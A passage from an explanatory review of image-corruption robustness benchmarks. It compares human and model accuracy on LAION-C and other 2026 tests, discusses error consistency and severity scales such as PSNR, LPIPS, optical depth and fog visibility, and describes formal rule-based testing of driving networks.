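The last limit is that people saw each image for a fifth of a second. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) reports that people who saw images for 100 milliseconds did 92 percent as well as people who saw them for two seconds, so a short glimpse may reduce accuracy only slightly when the object is easy to see. People seem to need more time for harder images. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), people who saw images for 40 milliseconds recognised 90.2 percent of upright objects but often failed on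 unusual poses, as networks do.

In *SATBench*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2022) asked 148 people to name objects in images with varying noise and blur when a beep sounded, 0.5 to 1.5 seconds after the image appeared. Accuracy rose with the time allowed at every level of noise and blur, and rose further without a deadline. The image stayed visible until the person answered, so the experiment does not separate the effect of more time to look from that of more time to decide and click.

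People would probably be more accurate with longer viewing times or better control over screens and attention. Either change would widen the gap wherever people already lead. The finding that no model matches human accuracy in Gaussian noise is therefore more reliable than the finding that three models beat people above 0.85, which might disappear if people had a second or two to look.

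## LAION-C: distortions on which the best models match people

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) used stranger distortions than Shen and colleagues had, tested more models, and showed people each image for 2.5 seconds instead of 0.2. The best models roughly equalled the best person on three of the six distortions and did much better on the other three.

### Blur and noise in the training data

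Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on ImageNet-C's corruptions. Developers who train on images scraped from the web can't comply, because the web is full of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. Many of them use LAION, a family of public datasets with hundreds of millions to billions of captioned web images. Li and colleagues argue that a high ImageNet-C score no longer shows that a model trained on web images can handle unfamiliar corruptions, since it may have seen the same ones in training. They offer three kinds of evidence.

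The LAION-C paper reports that a search of LAION-400M for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions easily turned up similar images for all four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital. This shows that such images are in the training data, but not that they are common or that they explain the high scores. The paper reports no such search for its new distortions. Some of these may also be on the web, since a public tool for making "glitch" pictures inspired the code for one of them.

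Models also score higher on ImageNet-C than on LAION-C when both use the same 16 classes. This is only weak evidence that LAION-C's distortions are new to the models, because a distortion that hides the object is hard even for a model that has often seen that distortion. Li and colleagues deliberately made the strongest levels of their distortions that hard.

The last piece of evidence is a distance between whole collections of images, the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A neural network, here a version of CLIP, which learned from web images and their captions, turns every image into a list of features. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of two collections, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the features vary within each, then

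$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and 70 for LAION-C. However, Li and colleagues give no figure for undistorted ImageNet photographs, which would also differ from LAION in subject and framing, so the corruptions in ImageNet-C could account for most of the 40 or almost none of it. A stronger distortion may also increase the distance whether or not it is new.

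The evidence makes it likely that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models, but it doesn't show how much of their success on ImageNet-C comes from familiarity. Training the same model with and without the blurred and noisy web images would test this more directly. Familiarity doesn't make a corruption harmless. In *SwordBench*, CLIP's accuracy drops visibly in Gaussian noise from level 3 and in shot noise from level 4. ImageNet-C also still ranks models much as LAION-C does. Across 40 models, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, which means that the two benchmarks put about 83 percent of model pairs in the same order.

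The argument separates two properties that ImageNet-C had combined: being natural and being unfamiliar to the model. Fog is natural, but a web-trained model has probably seen many foggy photographs. A picture redrawn in short vertical lines is probably new to the model, but no ordinary camera produces one. Testing how a car will perform in fog requires images of fog, however familiar they are to the model. Researchers need unfamiliar images to study how a model handles the unexpected, but scores on them do not estimate how often the model would fail on the road.

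### Six artificial distortions

Li and colleagues applied six distortions at five levels to 4,368 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, 273 for each of 16 broad classes such as bird, boat and tool.

| Distortion | What it does | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a piece of another photograph of similar colour | 4-pixel tiles | 28-pixel tiles |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and separates the colour channels | 4 regions | 20 regions |
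| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short line segments | 224 columns | 60 columns |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with circles, squares and stars | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Pastes on small patches of other photographs | 100 patches | 1,200 patches |
| Luminance checkerboard | Lightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid | Brightness ±50 | Brightness ±150 to 255 |

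(The paper's text describes the mosaic numbers as tiles per side, but its table calls them tile sizes. Only the second reading makes level 1 the easiest.)

LAION-C sets the strengths of its distortions by performance. Level 5 had to be strong enough that either people or a reference model, the vision transformer ViT-B, did no better than guessing. Accuracy starts out nearly perfect and falls over the lower levels towards this point. The car study looked for the point where people begin to fail and required nothing of models beyond it. LAION-C deliberately goes past that point to leave room for better models, so a low score at level 5 is not necessarily a defect.

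A distortion that reduces one observer to chance can leave another above chance. ViT-H, a larger transformer trained on LAION, still correctly classified 56.6 percent of the hardest checkerboard images and 47.1 percent of the hardest glitched ones.

### Nineteen people and 58 models

The human experiment took place in a darkened cabin, where a chin rest fixed the viewing distance. Nineteen students saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They practised on clean images and on distortions that did not appear in the main experiment, and could earn a bonus for high accuracy. Each classified 600 images, for a total of 11,400 trials.

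Li and colleagues tested 58 models and published separate scores for 18 of them. The table shows the best of these 18 for each distortion and its percentage accuracy, averaged over the five levels.

| Distortion | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Glitched | 78.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Vertical lines | 58.2 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 98.6 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
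| Geometric shapes | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 |

Each person saw only two of the distortions, so the "best person" score is the highest among about six people and is based on 300 images. Its standard error is up to 2.9 points, so the first three rows are close to ties. The gaps in the other three rows, 18 to 41 points, are far too large to be due to chance. The average person is the fairer comparison for an engineer deciding whether a model could replace a typical observer. One model, EVA02-L, beat the average person on all six distortions. Older designs did much worse. For example, a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet averaged 19.9 percent over the six, compared with 47.0 percent for the average person.

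Skill at recognising objects does not explain the models' lead on stickers and shapes. Li and colleagues estimate that these distortions hide 62 to 66 percent of the object at level 1 and over 90 percent at level 5. They suspect that models use what remains of the background. They also suggest that some models benefit from having been trained to fill in hidden parts of images. If so, these models have practised coping with missing parts, even though the stickers look new to them.

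Models that answer in words did fairly well overall, with GPT-4o averaging 54.1 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2. On mosaics, however, both scored below the average person, and their explanations show how they could be misled. Given an image of a piece of fruit rebuilt from small photographs, GPT-4o answered "butterfly" because it found butterflies in many of the tiles.

### What training can recover

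Li and colleagues trained ViT-H further on about 336,000 other ImageNet photographs with the same six distortions, to check whether the distortions destroy the information needed to recognise the object.

| Distortion | Before | After | Level 5 before | Level 5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | 14.7% | 47.7% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 19.4% | 90.0% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% | 47.1% | 93.4% |
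| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | 56.6% | 92.5% |

Accuracy also rose on shapes and stickers, but the paper's scores by level for these two don't match its averages.

Images with the hardest vertical lines thus contain enough information to identify nine objects in ten, although the same network identified fewer than two in ten before training. An image may therefore still be readable even when untrained people or networks fail to recognize it. Li and colleagues treat the accuracy after training as an upper bound for ordinary models, but it is a lower bound on the information in the images, since better training might recover more. The experiment doesn't show that the network learned to see as people do, and the people tested didn't get hundreds of thousands of practice images.

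### Equal accuracy and different mistakes

Suppose a person and a model each classify 60 of 100 images correctly. They may fail on the same 40 images or on mostly different ones. Error consistency, written κ, measures the overlap:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_e is the share expected if their mistakes are unrelated. In the example, p_e is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If the two agree on 64 images, κ is (0.64 − 0.52)/0.48 = 0.25. It would be 1 if they failed on the same images. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, when accuracies are equal, a κ of 0.25 is the agreement that would result if the model copied a quarter of its results from the person and produced the rest independently.

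On LAION-C, κ between models and people was at most about 0.45. Li and colleagues conclude that the models reach human accuracy in a different way from people. This is plausible, but κ is hard to interpret here because it also depends on accuracy. With the checkerboard accuracies in the table, 98.6 percent for the best model and 53.1 for the average person, κ could not exceed 0.03 even if the person got every image wrong that the model did. With the mosaic accuracies, it could reach 0.94. Mixing easy and hard images raises κ, since almost everyone is right at level 1 and wrong at level 5. Each image also received only one human answer, so we can't tell from the data how much two people would agree.

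Experiments with several people per image support the conclusion more strongly. When Klein and colleagues added confidence intervals to earlier results of this kind, the gap between people and models remained, but many differences among models were no longer significant. Xu and colleagues also found that people's mistakes were more like other people's than like any model's, though they tested older models such as CLIP.

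A newer test suggests that the gap is not inevitable. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes that ten people had classified. Thirty-four models were more accurate than people, and four of these, led by Claude Opus 4.6, were as consistent with people as people were with one another. The other 30 typically reached about 78 percent of that level of consistency. With only 80 images, the ranking of individual models is uncertain.

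Error consistency also ignores which wrong answer an observer gives. If a person calls a blurred bear a dog and a model calls it a chair, κ counts this as agreement. In *HumanDec*, Hou (2026) trained models on people's choices, including their mistakes. In a separate experiment, these models chose the same wrong class as a person 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points more often than models trained on correct labels. But in most comparisons, they were worse at predicting human choices overall.

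A person checking a model's work can catch more of its errors if the two make different mistakes. If each is right on 90 percent of images and their mistakes are unrelated, both fail on 1 percent of images, compared with 10 percent if they fail on the same ones.

### When human performance becomes a minimum

Hu and colleagues require a model to keep its accuracy wherever people keep theirs. If the best model is right on 98.6 percent of checkerboard images and the average person on 53.1 percent, a test limited to distortions that people can tolerate leaves out many images that the model still classifies correctly. It also can't distinguish this model from one that fails just beyond the human limit. Human performance is then only a minimum requirement, which the best models can exceed.

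Testing beyond that minimum requires correct answers that don't depend on people looking at the altered image. For fog or stickers, the original photograph provides them, because a car is still on the road when fog hides it from people. A handwritten digit has no correct answer apart from how people read it. If everyone reads an altered 8 as a 3, a network that still answers 8 is wrong, as in Tramèr and colleagues' experiment. A model may therefore reasonably outperform people when a change hides what is there, but not when it turns the image into a picture of something else.

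A correct answer on an image in which people see nothing may be a guess from the background. A network that answers "boat" because the image contains a strip of water will usually be right on ImageNet but wrong about an empty harbour, and nobody looking at the same image could correct the mistake. Testers should include similar scenes without the object before relying on such answers.

### Models of 2026

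Recent tests of multimodal models, which take both images and text, show that distortion still reduces accuracy, though the amount depends heavily on the task and the model. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), the strongest pixel noise lowered the accuracy of ten models on spatial and physical reasoning by 0.1 to 6.1 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 64.1 to 64.0 percent and Claude Opus 5 from 62.4 to 56.2. The noise had a standard deviation of 40. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, this is a moderate level, about 0.16 on the ImageNet-C scale, between levels 2 and 3. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), which used stronger corruptions, reports an average loss of about 11 points from noise across 14 models, while several other visual changes had little effect.

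Recognition of fine detail is more fragile. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) tested models on typography, such as recognising fonts. Blur lowered the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the tested models on clean images, by 17.3 points, while mild JPEG compression raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 53.5 to 61.8 percent. Recognition of text colour stayed above 90 percent even in badly degraded images. None of these three tests also tested people on the same distorted images, so they can't show whether people would have lost less accuracy.

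A model that could detect when an image was too degraded could pass it to a person. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, asked models to predict how much accuracy they would lose to blur, compression, occlusion and noise. For open models, the average loss of other models predicted the actual loss much better than the models' own predictions did. The predictions of GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came within 2 and 3 points of that average's accuracy but did not beat it.

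People still did much better than models on a test similar to the mosaics of LAION-C. For *GestaltBench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) hid words, animals and faces in dot patterns, fragments and other scenes, so that a viewer has to combine local pieces into a whole. Seven people identified 66.4 percent of a sample, while the best of 11 models identified 29.7 percent of the full set. The models could usually recognise animals that were not hidden, averaging 78.4 percent on ordinary animal photographs. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the researchers had removed images whose hidden content people could not recognise.

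How a model compares with people also depends on how the people were tested. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people the same 960 questions about undistorted images under several viewing conditions. When people saw an image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, they answered 66.9 percent correctly, and 13 of 20 models did better. When they read the question first and had unlimited time to look, they answered 81.0 percent correctly, and only six models did better. LAION-C's viewing time of 2.5 seconds falls between these conditions, so its human scores might rise with unlimited viewing, though probably not enough to close the 35-point gap on the checkerboard.

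*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with people on general vision benchmarks without added distortion. The model matched people at reading text, scoring 98.1 percent to their 98.0, but was well behind on a difficult recognition test, scoring 77.0 percent to their 98.9.

Averages like these can hide failures on particular images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 groups of four closely related questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture are not steaming. A model passes a group only if it answers every question correctly on all four tries. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8 percent of single tries and passed 92.4 percent of groups. For Claude Fable 5.2, the figures were 93.4 and 73.7 percent. Astra mostly failed the same questions each time. Even with four tries, it answered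 only 97.9 percent of questions correctly at least once. A tester would therefore learn little about such a model by rerunning the same image, and more by varying it.

About 73 percent of the wrong answers across 18 models were errors of visual perception, and 16 percent of the failed cases involved an object that was partly hidden or overlapping another. People were most accurate on the visual questions, where models were least accurate. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had failed and most people had solved, so the scores can't establish whether people or models see better overall. But they show that a model can fail on a clear photograph that people find easy, which a test made only of distorted images would miss.

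## What a severity level means in the benchmarks of 2026

"Level 3 blur" can mean very different pictures in two benchmarks, because their severity levels have no common unit. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* introduces COCO-Degradation, which makes the differences measurable. It applies 59 existing degradations, each at its original five levels, to 5,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection for testing object detectors. Of these degradations, 19 come from ImageNet-C and its extensions, 24 come from research on how people judge image quality, and 16 simulate camera failures such as a damaged focus motor.

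### Two labels for each degradation

Each degradation has one label for its cause and another for its visible effect. The cause is the stage of the imaging chain where the damage arises: the environment, the lens and sensor, the processing software (including compression), or data transfer. The effect is one of eleven categories, such as noise, blur, weather or occlusion. For example, sensor noise and noise from faulty bad-pixel correction have the same effect label but different causes.

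The cause of blur matters because it affects which parts of a picture are blurred and by how much. With a badly focused lens, an object's blur depends on its distance and the aperture. Motion blur depends on how far the camera or the object moves while the shutter is open, so it may smear a passing car and leave the road sharp. Smoothing by the camera's software often blurs the whole picture evenly. A detector that works on evenly blurred test images may therefore still fail on a car blurred by motion. The remedies also differ, since a shorter exposure reduces motion blur but does not refocus a lens.

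The two labels distinguish software smoothing from defocus and motion blur, but not defocus from motion blur, since both count as blur caused by the lens and sensor. The labels can help an engineer decide which part of a camera to examine, but they don't show how strong the damage is.

### Measuring the original levels

COCO-Degradation measures strength with three scores that compare an altered image with its original:

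- Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the average squared difference between pixel values in decibels (dB), and a lower value means more damage.
- Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small neighbourhoods, and is 1 for identical images.
- Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) measures how differently a trained neural network responds to the two images, and is 0 for identical images.

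Like VIF, which Hu and colleagues used to set human thresholds, all three require the undamaged original, so they can't be used on a photograph taken in real fog.

For pixel values between 0 and 1, PSNR is 10·log₁₀(1/MSE), where MSE is the mean squared difference. Gaussian noise at level 1 of ImageNet-C has a standard deviation of 0.08, so the mean squared difference is 0.0064 and

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{0.0064} \approx 21.9\ \text{dB}$$

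The measured average is 22.3 dB. At level 5, the same calculation gives 8.4 dB, but the measured value is 10.6 dB. The code clips pixel values to the valid range, which removes some of the noise, so even a known parameter doesn't fully determine how much an image changes.

The table shows measured values for five of the ImageNet-C degradations.

| Degradation | PSNR, level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | LPIPS, level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
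|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 | 15.8 | 10.6 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Fog | 13.9 | 12.3 | 11.8 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| JPEG compression | 28.1 | 26.7 | 24.4 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Spatter | 38.7 | 22.5 | 16.9 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Elastic stretching | 14.4 | 18.7 | 18.2 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.40 |

The steps are uneven. Spatter loses 13.9 dB between levels 1 and 2 but only 2.3 dB between levels 2 and 3. Elastic stretching changes the image more at level 1 than at level 3. (Its detector scores need particular caution, because the benchmark stretches the image without moving the boxes that mark the correct positions of objects.)

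PSNR and LPIPS also rank distortions differently. By PSNR, the mildest fog is stronger than level 3 noise, but by LPIPS it is weaker than level 1 noise. Fog changes the brightness of nearly every pixel, which lowers PSNR even where outlines remain visible.

### Two operators called "Gaussian blur"

Two of the sources for COCO-Degradation include an operator named "Gaussian blur". The ImageNet-C version is a stress test for models, while the version from image-quality research ranges from no visible loss to severe loss.

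| Gaussian blur | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, PSNR | 27.5 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 21.9 | 20.8 |
| Image quality, PSNR | unchanged | 35.6 | 27.4 | 24.2 | 21.3 |
| ImageNet-C, LPIPS | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Image quality, LPIPS | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.49 |

Level 3 of the image-quality blur is about as strong as level 1 of the ImageNet-C blur of the same name, and level 4 is close to ImageNet-C's level 2. At level 3, the ImageNet-C blur produces about 2.8 times the squared error of the image-quality blur. A model could seem much more robust to blur only because its developers used the milder version.

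These comparisons leave out SSIM because the published values appear to come from two different calculations. The two blurs that match at about 27.5 dB also have nearly equal LPIPS, but their SSIM values are 0.997 and 0.919.

The developers then ran the object detector YOLOv10-m on all the altered images and compared its mean average precision with its score on clean images. This score measures how accurately a detector finds objects, names them and places boxes around them. At the same severity level, the ImageNet-C degradations generally reduced the score more than the image-quality ones did. The simulated camera failures included abrupt breakdowns that the other two families seldom produce.

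The code for the image-quality distortions probably contains errors, which may explain the first result. Five of the 24 operators in this family, including impulse noise and colour shift, left the images unchanged at every level. JPEG compression, another of the 24, has a PSNR of 0.5 dB at level 5, which would require nearly every pixel to change from one end of the brightness range to the other. No normal JPEG compression does this. The developers give a different explanation, which is also plausible: researchers designed the image-quality distortions to span visible differences in quality, not to hide objects. The general comparison between families is unreliable until someone checks these operators, although the result for Gaussian blur does not depend on them.

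COCO-Degradation keeps the original levels in its main tests so results remain comparable with earlier work. Its software can also match levels by measured strength. The user chooses a score, and the program picks the original level closest to it. This helps with two versions of the same blur, but it doesn't make different kinds of damage equally difficult.

### Equal accuracy loss and equal image similarity

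One way to make severity levels comparable is to adjust every change until it lowers a model's accuracy by the same amount. In *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020) adjusted an adversarial attack and six other changes, including blur, noise and occlusion, so that each lowered a ResNet-152's accuracy by about 10 percentage points on each of five datasets. They then retrained the network on one kind of change at a time. Because the initial drops were about equal, they could compare how much of the lost accuracy each retrained network recovered.

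This procedure ensures that each change lowers one particular network's accuracy by the same amount. Concluding that the original ResNet-152 is equally robust to blur and noise would be circular, because the researchers chose the strengths to make that true. A second network might lose 5 points to the same blur and 15 to the same noise, which would show only how it differs from the first. Equally harmful changes can also differ in visibility, since an attack can lower accuracy by 10 points without people seeing it, while an occlusion with the same effect may cover much of the object. Gulshad and colleagues also required that people could still recognise the images, which measuring the network's accuracy can't establish.

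Levels based on image similarity avoid this circularity because they don't depend on a model's answers. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* tests classifiers that base each answer on named concepts a person can inspect. It introduces six sensor faults, including dead pixels, lost lines and patches that cover part of the lens. The researchers aimed for a PSNR near 25 dB and a high SSIM at level 1, and for 12 to 14 dB and an SSIM of 0.30 to 0.40 at level 5. They measured 500 image pairs per level and required the damage to increase with each level.

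The two scores are hard to control together. On ImageNet, only two of the six faults fall within both ranges at level 5. Salt-and-pepper noise has an SSIM of 0.14, while a solid patch over 30 percent of the image has 0.67 because it leaves the rest intact. Even where both scores match, accuracy can differ greatly. The table shows results for one of the tested classifiers, which labels 70 percent of clean images correctly.

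| Corruption | Level | PSNR | SSIM | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular grid of dead pixels | 1 | 24.3 | 0.72 | 63% |
| Motion blur | 1 | 23.7 | 0.73 | 57% |
| JPEG compression | 5 | 24.7 | 0.71 | 24% |

All three corruptions alter the image by about the same amount according to both scores, but compression lowers the classifier's accuracy by 46 points and the dead pixels lower it by 7. The researchers warn that their levels are comparable within one type of corruption but don't represent equal difficulty across types.

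### Physical quantities and real weather

When severity is given in a physical unit, an engineer can see which conditions a test represents. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) uses nine corruptions, which represent floods, fires, storms and dust, to test detectors that search drone images for missing people. It gives the severity of low light in stops of lost exposure, each of which halves the light. The three levels are 1.60, 2.94 and 4.47 stops, and the last leaves 4.5 percent of the light. At that level, none of the three detectors found anyone in either of the two datasets.

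For smoke and dust, they use the Koschmieder model of scattering. If J is the colour of an object in clear air, A the colour of the haze and t the share of the object's light that gets through, the camera records

$$I = Jt + A(1-t)$$

The researchers report the optical depth, τ = −ln t, where t is the fraction of light from the scene that reaches the camera. For smoke, the three levels have optical depths of 0.36, 0.80 and 1.39, and at the highest level t is about a quarter. A fire service that can estimate the optical depth of real smoke could look up the test result for the closest level, though the researchers did not fit their levels to any real fire or storm.

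Setting severity levels on a physical scale doesn't make different distortions equally difficult at the same level either. Smoke and dust at level 3 have almost the same optical depth and leave almost the same contrast, but one detector found 39.1 percent of people in the smoke and 5.8 percent in the dust. Vinaykumar and Kamasani conclude that contrast loss alone doesn't determine how hard detection is.

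The effect of a severity level also depends on the size of the objects. In AegisBench, motion blur scales with the width of the frame, so the strongest blur is 100 pixels long in one dataset and 16 in the other. Most people in both datasets are between about 32 and 96 pixels across, so the same level can blur a person beyond recognition in one dataset and only soften the outline in the other.

*CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026) avoids this problem in its benchmark for crowd-counting programs. It expresses blur as a fraction of the typical distance between neighbouring heads. The strongest motion blur is a quarter of that distance, which is 4.3 pixels in a typical image from one dataset and 8.7 in another. This method requires images in which someone has already marked the heads.

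Hasan and Peng compared their artificial weather with photographs of real weather, using contrast and colour saturation for rain, and brightness and saturation for snow. Every severity level had to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real photographs. This rules out weather that is far too strong or weak by these measures. As they acknowledge, it doesn't show that a model would make the same errors in real rain, because rain can hide different people in two pictures with the same contrast and saturation.

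They also reviewed altered training images to check that there was still visible evidence of the marked heads. Seven of the 23 corruptions crop, warp or cover the scene, so the benchmark removes hidden heads from the correct count. Otherwise, a program that counted only the visible people would appear to make errors. In one setting, a narrower field of view removed 80.3 percent of the heads.

CrowdCC's three levels still rank strength only within each type of corruption, and Hasan and Peng say they don't equate visual strength or counting difficulty across types. Loss of focus in the distance raised counting error by 18 percent at the lightest level and 182 percent at the highest, while shadows raised it by an average of 11.5 percent over all levels.

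### Cut-offs and softened labels

Benchmark designers also have to decide what to do when damage hides the object. *SwordBench* leaves out level 5 of ImageNet-C for this reason, while LAION-C deliberately includes such images. Removing level 5 from every corruption is crude, because level 5 JPEG compression has about the same LPIPS as level 2 Gaussian noise (0.416 and 0.419). The cut-off would discard the compressed images but keep noisy ones that differ from their originals at least as much.

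A gradual alternative comes from research on training. Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, lower the confidence of a training label as distortion grows. If φ is the strength of a distortion from 0 to 1, one version of their rule sets the confidence to

$$1 - \varphi^k\,(1-p_{\min})$$

Here p_min is the lowest confidence allowed, and k controls how quickly confidence falls. With ten classes, k = 2 and p_min = 0.1, confidence in the original label is 0.775 when half the image is covered and 0.1, the same as a random guess, when all of it is covered.

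Different distortions are again hard to match. Siedel and colleagues took some confidence curves from experiments with people and others from the accuracy of a separate network. They also tried five measures of image similarity, but none consistently tracked human or model accuracy across the transformations. They left these measures out of their training experiments.

Softened labels helped when training used random occlusion or noise. The benefit disappeared when training mixed 14 types of transformation, and strong softening could make models less robust. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, one softening rule lowered accuracy on corrupted images from 31.0 to 26.4 percent. This is evidence against using the rule in mixed training, but not against using softened labels in a test. A tester could compare a model's confidence with the share of people who recognise each image, instead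 of treating every image below a cut-off as perfectly clear and discarding the rest. That would require human answers for each type of distortion.

### A severity scale for a roadside camera in fog

PSNR would be a poor scale for the fog test of a fixed camera that must detect vehicles up to 80 metres away. For the fog among COCO-Degradation's simulated camera failures, PSNR is 10.5 dB at level 2 and 10.7 dB at level 5, so the thicker fog appears slightly milder. LPIPS rises from 0.33 to 0.69 over the same levels, but weather reports don't give a road operator LPIPS values.

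Visibility in metres is more useful. Define it as the distance V at which fog reduces contrast to 5 percent of its value in clear air. In the Koschmieder model with even fog, the share of contrast left at distance d is then

$$t = e^{-3.0\,d/V}$$

| Visibility | Contrast left at 20 metres | Contrast left at 80 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 400 metres | 86% | 55% |
| 200 metres | 74% | 30% |
| 100 metres | 55% | 9% |
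| 50 metres | 30% | 0.8% |

Suppose a car differs from the road by 100 of 255 brightness steps. If the camera records brightness linearly, fog with a visibility of 50 metres reduces this difference to 30 steps at 20 metres and to less than one step at 80 metres. One severity level for the whole picture would combine an easy detection with a nearly impossible one, so the engineer should use these four visibilities as levels and report the results separately by distance. Because the camera doesn't move, a single survey of the road gives the distances needed to generate the fog.

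The scale still doesn't show where people stop recognising cars in fog, because Hu and colleagues did not test this. To find out, the engineer needs a new experiment in which people view images from this camera and can answer "cannot tell". The detector should keep its clear-weather accuracy wherever people keep theirs. In thicker fog, even a better model may not be able to find the cars, but the engineer should still record the missed ones because a hidden car can cause a collision.

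Finally, the engineer should photograph the road in real fog, with a visibility sensor beside the camera, and compare detection rates at the same visibility and distance. This step matters because Agnihotri and colleagues found a weak correlation between simulated and real fog. If the detector meets its requirement down to a visibility of 200 metres, and local records show 60 hours a year of thicker fog, the operator knows the road needs another safeguard for those hours.

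## Driving rules and Mars rocks: stating when performance must hold

If a roadside detector only has to work while visibility is at least 200 metres, that limit is part of its requirement. In program verification, which proves that software does what it should, such a limit is called a precondition. When the input meets the precondition, the output must meet a stated requirement, called the postcondition. For a square root routine, the precondition is that the input is not negative, and the postcondition is that the output squared equals the input. If someone enters −4, the routine may return anything, because the requirement doesn't cover negative inputs.

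An ordinary pixel-budget test has the same form. For a photograph x̂ of class y and a classifier f, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, write it as

$$\forall x:\ \|x-\hat{x}\|\le\varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ f(x)=y$$

This is worst-case robustness for a single photograph. Its precondition limits only pixel distance, not what the image shows, so it also covers an 8 that someone has turned into a 3. Casadio and colleagues note that a dataset may contain "uncertain" images, for which a small change should ideally alter the class. The human-tolerated ranges for car recognition replace this distance in the precondition with visual change, and the proofs about rotation replace it with a range of angles.

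In *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) separate the requirement that an altered image be admissible from the requirement that it be close to the original. An engineer can then allow "any picture of this junction in which the sign is legible" without defining those pictures by their distance from the original. They also describe tests in which an error counts only if it makes the whole system violate its specification, so a car that overlooks an obstacle but brakes anyway has not failed.

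### A rule for the car and the features it ignores

In *SEFAR*, Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) test networks against rules of this kind. One rule is that the car must not accelerate if another vehicle is within 10 metres, ahead and in the same lane. Their tool, SeFaR, checks whether a network still obeys the rule after a change to something the rule doesn't mention, such as the other vehicle's colour.

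Let N be the network, φₓ the precondition, φᵧ the postcondition, and Δ(x, f) the image x after an edit to feature f. For every image x and every feature f that is irrelevant to the precondition, the requirement is

$$\big(\varphi_x(x)\Rightarrow\varphi_y(N(x))\big)\ \Rightarrow\ \big(\varphi_x(\Delta(x,f))\Rightarrow\varphi_y(N(\Delta(x,f)))\big)$$

If the network obeys the rule on the original image, it must also obey it on the edited one. An if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. A failure therefore requires that the network obeyed the rule on the original image, that the edited image still shows a vehicle within 10 metres ahead, and that the car now accelerates. Because images on which the network already broke the rule can't count as failures, the test, like correctness preservation, doesn't measure how often the network is wrong to begin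 with.

An earlier definition required the network to give exactly the same output before and after the edit. That is too strict for a driving network, whose outputs are an acceleration and a steering angle. A car may reasonably brake harder behind a truck than behind a small car, and the new formula allows this because both responses satisfy "must not accelerate".

A feature is irrelevant if changing it cannot affect whether the precondition holds. For the 10-metre rule, the background and the other vehicle's colour and type are irrelevant, but its distance and lane are relevant. Which features are irrelevant depends on the rule. Vehicle type is relevant to a rule against passing a stopped school bus, because the rule no longer applies if the bus is changed into a saloon car.

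SeFaR leaves this judgement to a domain expert, who arranges the irrelevant features in trees. For example, "vehicle in front" branches into type and colour, and type branches into truck, bus and sedan. A placeholder on a branch lets the tool add features that the expert did not list.

### Editing, testing and looking for a common cause

The test runs in a loop:

1. Start with 100 images that meet the precondition and on which the network obeys the rule.
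2. Ask an image-editing model to change one feature and leave the rest of the scene alone. Ten edits per image give 1,000 tests.
3. Run the network and keep the edited images on which it breaks the rule.
4. Ask a multimodal model how each of these differs from its original, and group descriptions that mean the same thing.
5. Use the largest groups to choose more specific features for the next round.

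For the 10-metre rule, the first round replaced the whole vehicle in front. The failures suggested that colour and type mattered, so later rounds changed only one of these at a time. The analysis identified blue, green and teal, although teal was not in the expert's tree.

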